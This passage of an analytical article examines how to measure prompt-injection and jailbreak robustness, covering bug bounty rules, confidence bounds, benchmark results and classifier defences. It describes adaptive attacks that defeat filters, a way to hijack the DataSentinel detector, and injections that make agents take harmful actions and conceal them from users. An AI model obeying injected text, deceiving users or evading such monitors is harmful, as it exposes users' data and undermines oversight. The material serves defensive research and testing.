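The rule also excludes attacks that could do serious damage. If an attacker emails 1,000 people and the attack works 5% of the time, the expected number of victims is 50. Sending more emails costs the attacker almost nothing. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, says many traditional bounties also require an exploit to work at least half the time. It argues that applying this requirement naively to a probabilistic system would exclude most real findings.

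NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* takes a similar view of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. A single occurrence shows that a failure is possible, and NVIDIA doesn't consider repeatability interesting when looking for new weaknesses. This is a good reason to investigate a rare failure, but a company running a bounty also has to decide which reports are worth its staff's time.

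The main argument for a threshold is the effort of triage, which means sorting and checking reports. If an attack works half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of showing it at least once. An attack that works 5% of the time needs 59 attempts for a similar chance, and a mistaken report could take as long to dismiss. The number of reports is also growing. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports a notable rise in submissions to Microsoft, and Google says AI has made long write-ups effortless to produce. Anthropic may close AI-written reports that describe false or merely theoretical flaws, and it requires a working proof of concept.

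A threshold may also favour reports that engineers can act on. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, OpenAI wants to pay for bug fixes rather than general product improvements. An attack that works half the time gives engineers something specific to fix and a quick way to check whether the fix worked. One that works 5% of the time might only show that the model is slightly vulnerable to many attacks, which is harder to fix.

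These are reasonable grounds for limiting what OpenAI pays for, but an attack that works 5% of the time still isn't safe to ignore. A company could accept rarer attacks if the researcher had already made enough attempts and supplied the server logs, since the researcher would then have done most of the work of confirming the attack. It could also pay less for an attack that rarely works instead of excluding it. Microsoft already considers ease of exploitation when it rates the severity of AI flaws.

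### How the other rules compare

Microsoft's Copilot rules and Anthropic's policy for its software both require that a flaw be reproducible but set no minimum success rate. Google's rules for AI products, as SecurityWeek describes them, focus on what the attack does to the victim.

| Company | Requirement | Common exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Third-party prompt injection must work at least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks |
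| Microsoft | The flaw must be reproducible on the latest version of the product | Prompt injection that affects only the attacker; models that pretend to run code |
| Google | The attack must have a security effect, such as changing a victim's data or leaking it without approval | Problems with the content of replies |
| Anthropic | The report must be detailed enough to reproduce the flaw and include a working proof of concept | Jailbreaks and hallucinations, which have a separate reporting route |

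Microsoft also pays much less for incomplete reports. A critical code-injection flaw can earn $30,000 with a complete report and $3,000 with an incomplete one. Stricter requirements for a complete report apply from 20 October 2026.

Anthropic's jailbreak bounty pays up to $35,000 for a new technique that "reliably" gets harmful answers to a wide range of questions. This is stricter than requiring the same answer twice, although Anthropic doesn't define "reliably" as a percentage.

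GitHub's rules come closest to distinguishing soft controls from hard ones. GitHub won't pay for a report showing only that hidden text can influence its coding assistant. It may pay if the assistant reaches a repository (a project's store of files) outside the one it was assigned, or gets its changes into a protected branch without the required review. Both attacks cross a limit that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, which makes them easier to verify. If the flaw is in the code that enforces the limit, an engineer may be able to reproduce it by sending the request directly, without the model. But these rules leave out attacks in which the assistant misuses access it is supposed to have.

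### What a usable report contains

A report on the inbox assistant might include the following.

| Item | Example | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts and successes | 10 successes in 50 attempts, each in a new session | Shows how often the attack works and how precise the estimate is |
| Model version | The model's full name and the time of each attempt | Shows whether the company is testing the same model |
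| Settings | The temperature, system prompt, connected tools and permissions | Lets an engineer recreate the setup |
| Full record | Everything the model read and wrote, with every tool call and result, including failed attempts | Shows where successful and failed runs diverged |
| Observed effect | The marker reached the test server in 10 attempts, and in none of 50 runs without the attack | Rules out an invented secret or a false claim of success |

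The researcher should own the victim's account, as OpenAI requires, so that a successful attack doesn't expose anyone else's data. Microsoft has also asked researchers to describe how they expected the system to behave, which helps when people disagree about whether an action was a flaw.

The researcher should finish writing the attack before counting successes. Someone who tries 100 different emails, each with a 1% chance of working, has a 63% chance of seeing at least one succeed. Reporting only that success would make the email look much more reliable than it is. New attempts with the same email give a fairer estimate.

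If an attack succeeds in 10 of 50 attempts, its estimated success rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. An engineer who wants a 95% chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once should therefore plan for 26 attempts, which is enough at a rate of 11%, instead of the 14 needed at 20%.

Users of a commercial chatbot often can't see its exact version or temperature, but they can record the time of each attempt and, for Copilot, the conversation ID that Microsoft requests. The company can then check its records for the model and settings that produced the reply.

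## How much testing shows that a soft control works?

To be 95% confident that a soft control fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a company needs about 3,000 test attempts without a failure. To show that it fails less than once in a million, the company needs about three million. The result applies only to the version tested and to attacks like those in the test. Confirming that a reported attack works is easier, because one clear success is enough. If every attack in a test fails, the control may work well, or the tester may have stopped too soon.

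### The rule of three

Suppose an inbox assistant has a fixed but unknown probability $p$ of obeying a malicious email. Each test email is then like a draw from a bag with an unknown share of red balls. If a tester sends $n$ emails and the results are independent, the chance that the assistant resists all of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

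$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which leaves $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Attempts without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
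| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound. In a test of 300 attempts, a single failure raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. The rule also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it detects only 80% of them, 300 clean results provide only as much evidence as 240 would with a perfect judge, and the bound rises to 1.25%.

The test attempts also have to resemble the real ones. Most real emails contain no attack, so a 1% failure rate against attacks doesn't mean that 1% of all emails cause a leak. The rate can also vary greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment succeeded, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded.

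It is hard to make test attempts independent. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests, describes a test with 10 attempts in each of 129 simulated web environments containing attacks. No attack succeeded when auto mode's classifier and a detector for injected instructions were switched on. Treating the 1,290 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.23% on the attack success rate. But if the model resists an attack once, it will probably resist it again in the same environment. A more cautious calculation counts only the 129 environments and gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of environments where an attack would succeed.

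### An attacker with 100 attempts

The formula for reproducing a reported attack also applies to an attacker who keeps trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts. The formula gives 9.5% for $p = 0.001$ and $k = 100$.

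The figures come from Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic's system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, gives more detail about the test, which had 19 scenarios. After 100 attempts, the success rate against Opus 4.7 was 6.0% with extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before acting, and 4.8% without it. Anthropic called the 100 attempts "adaptive" in its earlier post, but according to the system card, Gray Swan chose attacks from an existing pool that had already worked on several models.

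Rounding could explain most of the gap between 9.5% and the measured figures. A single-attempt rate of 0.062% rounds to 0.1% and gives 6.0% after 100 attempts. For 4.8%, the rate would have to be 0.049%, just too low to round to 0.1%.

Another possible explanation is that some scenarios are harder to break than others. If 18 of the 19 scenarios were unbreakable and attacks on the last one succeeded 1.9% of the time, the average single-attempt rate would be 0.1%. After 100 attempts on each, the weak scenario would have an 85% chance of being broken and the others would still have none, so the average would be 4.5%. The formula's curve flattens as $p$ rises, so whenever the scenarios differ in difficulty, the average result after repeated attempts is lower than the formula gives for the average $p$.

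We can't tell from the Opus 4.7 figures which explanation is right, but figures for other models can help. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older model. Anthropic has replaced ART for newer models because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and Gray Swan built it with the British and US governments' AI testing institutes and several developers.

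| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (new benchmark) | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (new benchmark) | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (new benchmark) | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |

Rounding errors are too small to explain the other four gaps. GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt rate would have to be about 1.5%, half the reported figure, to produce 20.0% after 15 attempts. Unequal difficulty is the more likely cause, and probably explains part of the Opus 4.7 gap too.

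These figures are hard to compare with other developers' own, because VentureBeat found in mid-2026 that only Anthropic showed how attacks' success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks, and Google published no injection benchmark for Gemini. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore Anthropic's measurement of a competitor's model. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but it tested the others through their public services, which may have had some.

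The formula can also give too low an answer because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure may become more likely to succeed with every try.

### Many attempts on a few scenarios

Which model looks safer can depend on whether testers count successful attempts or scenarios with at least one success. For the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, to make 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 2.34% against Opus 4.7, so the older model looks about three times as robust. But Shade succeeded at least once in 23 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 24 against Opus 4.7. By that count the newer model looks slightly better, though a difference of one scenario is too small to mean much.

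A count of broken scenarios can also depend on a single lucky attempt. Anthropic ran a similar test on 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. When it turned the safeguards on for Opus 4.8 with thinking, the share of broken scenarios rose from 50% to 57.1% because one scenario went from 0 successes in 200 attempts to 1. The share of successful attempts, however, fell from 7.14% to 5.11%.

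Counting attempts avoids this problem, but it makes the test look larger than it is. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If a test makes $m$ attempts in each scenario, $n$ in total, and the results within a scenario have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Fourteen scenarios with 200 attempts each make 2,800 attempts. If outcomes within the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1, those attempts provide about as much information about scenarios in general as 134 independent attempts. A tester with a fixed budget therefore usually learns more from adding scenarios than from repeating existing ones.

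### The US government's hijacking experiments

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a direct test of repeated attempts to hijack an AI agent. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to indirect prompt injection. CAISI staff tested it with AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack and banking.

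For the repeated test, the staff chose five malicious tasks. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the worst was to steal and delete the user's five largest files and demand a ransom. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each attempt, almost all would have succeeded within 25 attempts. Even a 12% chance per attempt would have produced a 96% success rate. Some attacks must therefore have had very little chance of working, as in the Anthropic figures.

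CAISI also warns that the average success rate doesn't show how much damage each attack would do. Attacks using the ransom task succeeded less often than average but would cause much more damage than a harmless email, so a company should look at the rate for each task. The choice of attacks mattered even more than the number of attempts. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model, the success rate on tasks they had held back rose from 11% to 81%.

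Both institutes later worked on a much larger test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and conceal it from the user in the final reply. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that participants found at least one successful attack on every model.

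On each model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, without the slowdown expected if participants were running out of weaknesses. But many of these successes may have exploited the same weakness, because the researchers removed only exact duplicates. One participant's template, with small changes, accounted for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios.

These rates are a poor guide to how often real attacks succeed. The participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which made their task easier than a real attacker's. A few skilled people also disproportionately influenced the results. For agents that use tools, Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% (95% confidence interval 4.68% to 4.96%). The interval is narrow because the participants made so many attempts, but a different group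 might have produced a rate well outside it.

The attack success rate depends heavily on which attacks are used. For Opus 4.5, it was 0.5% over all attempts in the competition, 2.5% when the researchers reran a selection of attacks that had succeeded on at least one model, and 4.7% on Gray Swan's earlier benchmark of very strong attacks.

### Checking a fix

Suppose a company finds that its assistant obeys 2% of malicious emails, retrains the model, and hopes that the rate is now 1%. To compare the versions, it needs roughly

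$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent attempts on each, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the old and new failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference between two equally good versions to 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. With rates of 2% and 1%,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0196 + 0.0099)}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

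| Old rate | New rate | Attempts on each version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 520 |

Each time the failure rate drops tenfold, showing that a fix has halved it takes about ten times as many attempts. Improving a soft control therefore makes the next improvement harder to measure. A large improvement takes fewer attempts to detect, as the last row shows.

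A smaller test can easily give the wrong impression. With 300 attempts on each version, the company would expect six failures from the old model and three from the new one. But the new model would have about a one in five chance of failing at least as often as the old one, which could lead the company to discard a fix that works.

The comparison covers only those two versions. If an engineer later edits one sentence of the system prompt, the probability of every reply can change, and nobody can tell from reading the edit which refusals will become less likely. The old test results are still a reasonable first guess about the new system, but they no longer give an upper bound on its failure rate.

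A newer model can also be worse. In Anthropic's computer-use test, the success rate of single attempts rose from 0.46% on Opus 4.7 to 7.14% on Opus 4.8, with thinking on and no extra safeguards. It fell back to 0.54% on Opus 5, according to Anthropic's later card. About 125 independent attempts on each version would usually detect a rise as large as the one from 4.7 to 4.8. A company can therefore check for large setbacks after every update, even if it can't check for small ones.

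In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out that a provider may replace the model without notice. Customers would therefore have to repeat the test on a schedule as well as after their own changes.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Most tests record only whether each reply was harmful. A harmless reply doesn't show whether the model had a one in 100 or a one in a billion chance of giving a harmful one. Joshi and colleagues argue that testing with one deterministic reply per prompt systematically underestimates the risk of rare dangerous outputs, and that testers should sample many replies to each prompt and vary its wording.

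Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures at a scale they haven't tested. They call the chance that a given query produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. The method works as follows:

1. The tester collects a sample of queries, perhaps 1,000, and measures the elicitation probability $p$ of each.
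2. The tester converts each probability to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. The tester takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high.
4. The tester extends the line to the number of queries expected in live use, reads off the score of the worst query, and converts it back to a probability.

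The straight line is an assumption based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume the Gumbel pattern, which makes this relationship nearly a straight line.

For example, suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.01%, and the top 0.1% have at least 0.1%. From the first threshold to the second, $-\ln p$ falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Extending the line reduces $-\ln p$ by another quarter of its current value for each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

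| How rare the query is | $-\ln p$ | Chance of a harmful reply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | Forecast |

A test of these 1,000 queries with one reply each would probably show no failures, and the rule of three would put the average failure rate below 0.3%. But the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to work about once in 50 tries, and someone who found that query could keep repeating it.

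To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to make forecasts, which they compared with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, they computed the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less compute than sampling thousands of replies.

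The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, this rose to 86%. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. A forecast that is too low could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten.

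In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error was much lower, a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

These results are good enough to give a developer an early warning, but they depend on live queries coming from the same source as the test queries. Attackers who change their approach after seeing the model's replies break this assumption, and the researchers did not study such attackers. They also never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking that would be too expensive. A forecast that relies on ten queries can also change a lot if the sample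 includes one unusually effective query.

### Testing a hard control

The send function that blocks email to outsiders needs a different kind of test, because running one case 300 times adds almost nothing to running it once. The function returns the same result for the same address every time, as long as its code and its list of company domains stay the same.

An engineer instead writes a case for each way the rule could apply. The function should accept a colleague's address and reject a customer's. It should also reject a message to a colleague with an outsider copied in, and an address whose domain merely contains the company's name. Someone has to decide whether capital letters matter and what happens when the address is blank. If a bug turns up later, the engineer fixes it and adds the case to a set of regression tests, which run after every change to the code to check that the bug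 has not come back.

If the function is small enough, an engineer may be able to prove that it lets a message out only if every recipient's domain is on the list. A proof covers every possible address, which no set of tests could do. This is one reason Anderson wanted a reference monitor to be small. But the proof covers only the function and the rule as the engineer wrote them, not other routes out of the company such as calendar invitations.

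The tests and the rule must also cover every case that matters. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran in an isolated environment that allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, because the product needs them. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The control let the files through because their destination was on the allowlist, as its rule required. A test that checked only destinations would have passed no matter how many times it was run.

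Anthropic's fix rejects any request that doesn't carry the session's own credential. A single regression test can confirm this by sending a request with a different credential and checking that the control refuses it. Anthropic also warns about symlinks, files that point to other locations. If the code checks a path before following the link, an agent may escape from an approved folder. A test with one such link would reveal this flaw on the first run, but tests with ordinary files never would.

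## What happens when the attacker adapts to a soft control?

A soft control that stops almost every known attack often fails once an attacker studies it and adjusts. In 2025, researchers bypassed all 12 defences they tested, even though the reported attack success rates for most of them were near zero. The best classifiers take much longer to bypass, and they work better when ordinary code limits how many attempts an attacker can make.

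### Chosen inputs and average failure rates

An inbox assistant might face a million possible attack emails, of which 100 always fool it and the rest never do. A randomly chosen email has a 0.01% chance of working. A company that tests 3,000 random emails has a 74% chance of seeing no failures. If it sees none, it would correctly conclude that the average failure rate is probably below 0.1%. But an attacker who finds one of the 100 will succeed every time they send it.

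If $p(x)$ is the chance that email $x$ works, and testers draw their emails from some collection $D$, then the test and the attacker are concerned with different quantities:

$$\text{test: } \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[p(x)] \qquad\qquad \text{attacker: } \max_x \, p(x)$$

The first is an average, which can be low even when the second, a worst case, is high, because the emails that work may be rare in the collection or missing from it.

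Feedback helps an attacker find emails that get past a soft control. Suppose an email works only if the attacker gets ten details right, such as its tone and its supposed sender, and each detail has two options. A random guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of working. If the assistant's replies show whether each change helped, the attacker can settle one detail at a time and needs at most 11 attempts. Real replies are harder to interpret, but they still let an attacker improve an email that almost worked.

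### Twelve defences and their adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how much difference it makes when attackers adapt to each of 12 defences. Developers had mostly tested these defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or against automated attacks that weren't tailored to the defence. For example, MetaSecAlign's developers reported a 2% attack success rate, and DataSentinel's reported almost no missed attacks.

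| Type | Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt that an optimiser tuned against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
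| Training | StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Does the same, with agents as one target | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | 90% or more |
| Filter | PIGuard | Does the same | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | DataSentinel | Checks whether a second model still follows a hidden instruction | Every case tested |
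| Secret knowledge | MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and flags tool calls that recur | 95% |

All the attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes texts, scores the system's response to each, and revises the most promising ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways.

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of wording would help. The researchers used one only against RPO, and they consider such methods unreliable for language models.
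- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for texts that score well. The attacking model has five rounds in each session to improve a text.
- Search has one language model rewrite the best earlier attempts while another rates the results from 1 to 10. It stops after 800 attempts.
- People write and revise the texts themselves.

Automated scoring can go wrong. Against StruQ, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing about the defence. The researchers therefore checked every successful attack by hand.

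The search results show how misleading a fixed attack can be. These figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacked in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the simulated office environment that CAISI also used.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median attempts to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
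| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard each blocked the fixed attack in every scenario, but the adaptive search succeeded against each of them in most scenarios. PIGuard resisted the search best, but the agent completed only about half as many user tasks with PIGuard in place.

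A scenario counts as broken if any of the 800 attempts works, so a 90% rate means a persistent attacker with good feedback will probably find an email that succeeds.

The results also depend on the model. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search broke 75% of scenarios with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, which fits the Gemini results but seems too strong for GPT-5 Mini. They expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but didn't test this.

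### The human competition

More than 500 people took part in the human arm, which offered $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, then revise their text and try again. Each challenge was beaten by at least one participant. People collectively succeeded in all 29 scenarios that they and the search both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%.

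The 100% figure combines all participants' efforts. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The success rate per submission was often low. In a challenge with MELON and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasons before acting, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without MELON. Other defences appeared to make attacks easier, probably because participants varied in skill and some may have resubmitted the same text many times.

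The study has other limits. It used different benchmarks for different defences, so the rates can't be used to rank them. It gave the search each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. It also aimed to find out whether an attack was possible, and did not measure the resources an attack would take.

Nasr and colleagues left out plan-then-execute defences because an attack on a plan fixed in advance was certain to fail in most of their scenarios.

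### A detector that obeys the text it reads

DataSentinel uses a method called known-answer detection. Before the main model reads an email, the software tells a second model to repeat a random string and ignore the text that follows, which is the email. If the second model returns the string, the software treats the email as clean. Otherwise, the software flags the email, because something in it has presumably distracted the second model. An attacker has almost no chance of guessing the string.

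Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, showed that the attacker doesn't have to guess. The detector reads the string and the email together, so a malicious email can lead the detector to return the string and lead the main model to do something else. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the probability that the detector follows its own instruction, and $\epsilon_2$ the probability that it follows the attacker's. It returns the string in both cases, so

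$$P(\text{missed attack}) = \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$$

DataSentinel makes this worse by training the detector to be easier to hijack, so that an ordinary injection will stop it from returning the string. This reduces $\epsilon_1$ but increases $\epsilon_2$, which gives an informed attacker more control over the answer.

In a test with 500 random strings, the attack extracted the string 94% of the time on average. Choudhary and colleagues then tried seven kinds of injected task, with 600 inputs for each. The detector caught 1% to 13% of the attacks for six of the tasks and 53.5% for the seventh, text summarisation, which its developers had used in training. The main models carried out the attacker's task up to 88% of the time.

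These tasks included grammar correction and spam detection, and none involved sending data anywhere. The attacker knew the wording of the detector's instruction, though not the string. But MELON, which relies on a different hidden instruction, has a similar weakness. With one model, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios before the attacker knew how it worked, and in 95% afterwards.

An ordinary classifier doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker can't command it by email, but its score still depends on the attacker's words. Many of the texts that passed the filters in Nasr and colleagues' tests looked like routine office notes, and a filter strict enough to catch them would block many real notes too. The domain check on the send function doesn't have this problem because it doesn't examine the message's text.

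### Constitutional Classifiers

The strongest published case for a soft control comes from Anthropic's classifiers against universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most questions in a field. The classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such help is easier to detect than prompt injection, because dangerous chemistry looks less like ordinary office work than a malicious email does.

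Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests. According to an unofficial copy of that post on learn-anthropic.pages.dev, 183 people competed for rewards of up to $15,000 over more than 3,000 hours, and none found a universal jailbreak. The copy also reports that a later version cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that version raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38% and computing costs by 23.7%, and participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

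*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further attacks on this design, which used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Some attackers scattered pieces of a request through a longer harmless text. Others had the model disguise its answer, which the output classifier judged without seeing the question.

These tricks give the attacker less accurate answers, because the model has to decode the request and disguise its answer. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

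Anthropic then built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question, and worked on reducing the compute it needs. In the latest version, a small probe reads the main model's internal activity as that model generates its answer. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores.

Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight weapons questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

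| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Latest version | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The latest version refuses about one request in 2,000 and uses a small fraction of the compute that the earlier one did. In roughly 1,736 hours of attacks, nobody found a strategy that got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail. Attackers did find one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

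The savings are clearer than the gain in robustness. If the latest version were only as robust as the two-stage one, 198,000 attempts would still find at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. Even if it were only as robust as the earlier design, the chance would be about 12%. The campaigns also differed in their questions and rewards.

A bounty also attracts only some attackers. No participant found a strategy that beat the two-stage version on all eight questions, but experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks using substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak of the latest version.

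Even a strong classifier gives no protection when it is off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports an 11-month gap in Anthropic's own coverage. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around a classifier can work as jailbreaks.

### Is 95% a failing grade?

Simon Willison, a software developer who often writes about prompt injection, distrusts products that claim to stop 95% of attacks. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he explains that in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". Willison (2025) answers the common objection that no security fix is perfect with the example of SQL injection, which programmers can prevent completely. If a programmer makes a mistake, correcting it restores full protection.

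This is a good argument against relying on a filter alone, but a weaker one against having a filter at all, since David C warned that prompt injection may never have such a fix. Willison advises restricting what an agent can do once it has read untrusted text, and a company can do that and keep the filter.

Supporters of soft controls argue that they make attackers work harder, give defenders a chance to detect failed attempts, and work better in layers. The argument about layers is the easiest to overstate. If two filters each miss 5% of attacks independently, together they miss 0.25%, but an attacker keeps revising a text until it passes both. Nasr and colleagues found that combining filters didn't stop their attacks. Layers help more when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and classifier made different mistakes, and that the two together resisted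 a fixed set of jailbreaks better than either did alone.

The argument about attacker effort also has a gap, because an attacker may do the work once and then share the result. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* describes a man who posted jailbreaks on a forum in March and by June was selling a hacking tool built on them. Anthropic takes this into account when grading jailbreaks that help with hacking. Its scheme considers how easily others could find the technique or turn it into a tool, and how many capabilities it unlocks, according to El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026).

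Who is right depends on how harm accumulates across successful attacks. Willison's grade is fair when an outsider wants details of the company's unannounced project, because one successful email is enough. If a filter stops 95% of independent attempts, the attacker has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once in 60 emails, and an attacker who learns from failures may need fewer.

If a criminal sends one malicious email to each of 100,000 people and each one that gets through costs its victim $100, a filter that stops 95% cuts the losses from $10 million to $500,000. The filter is worth having even though it fails 5,000 times. But if the criminal finds new wording that always passes, the full loss would return until someone blocks that wording.

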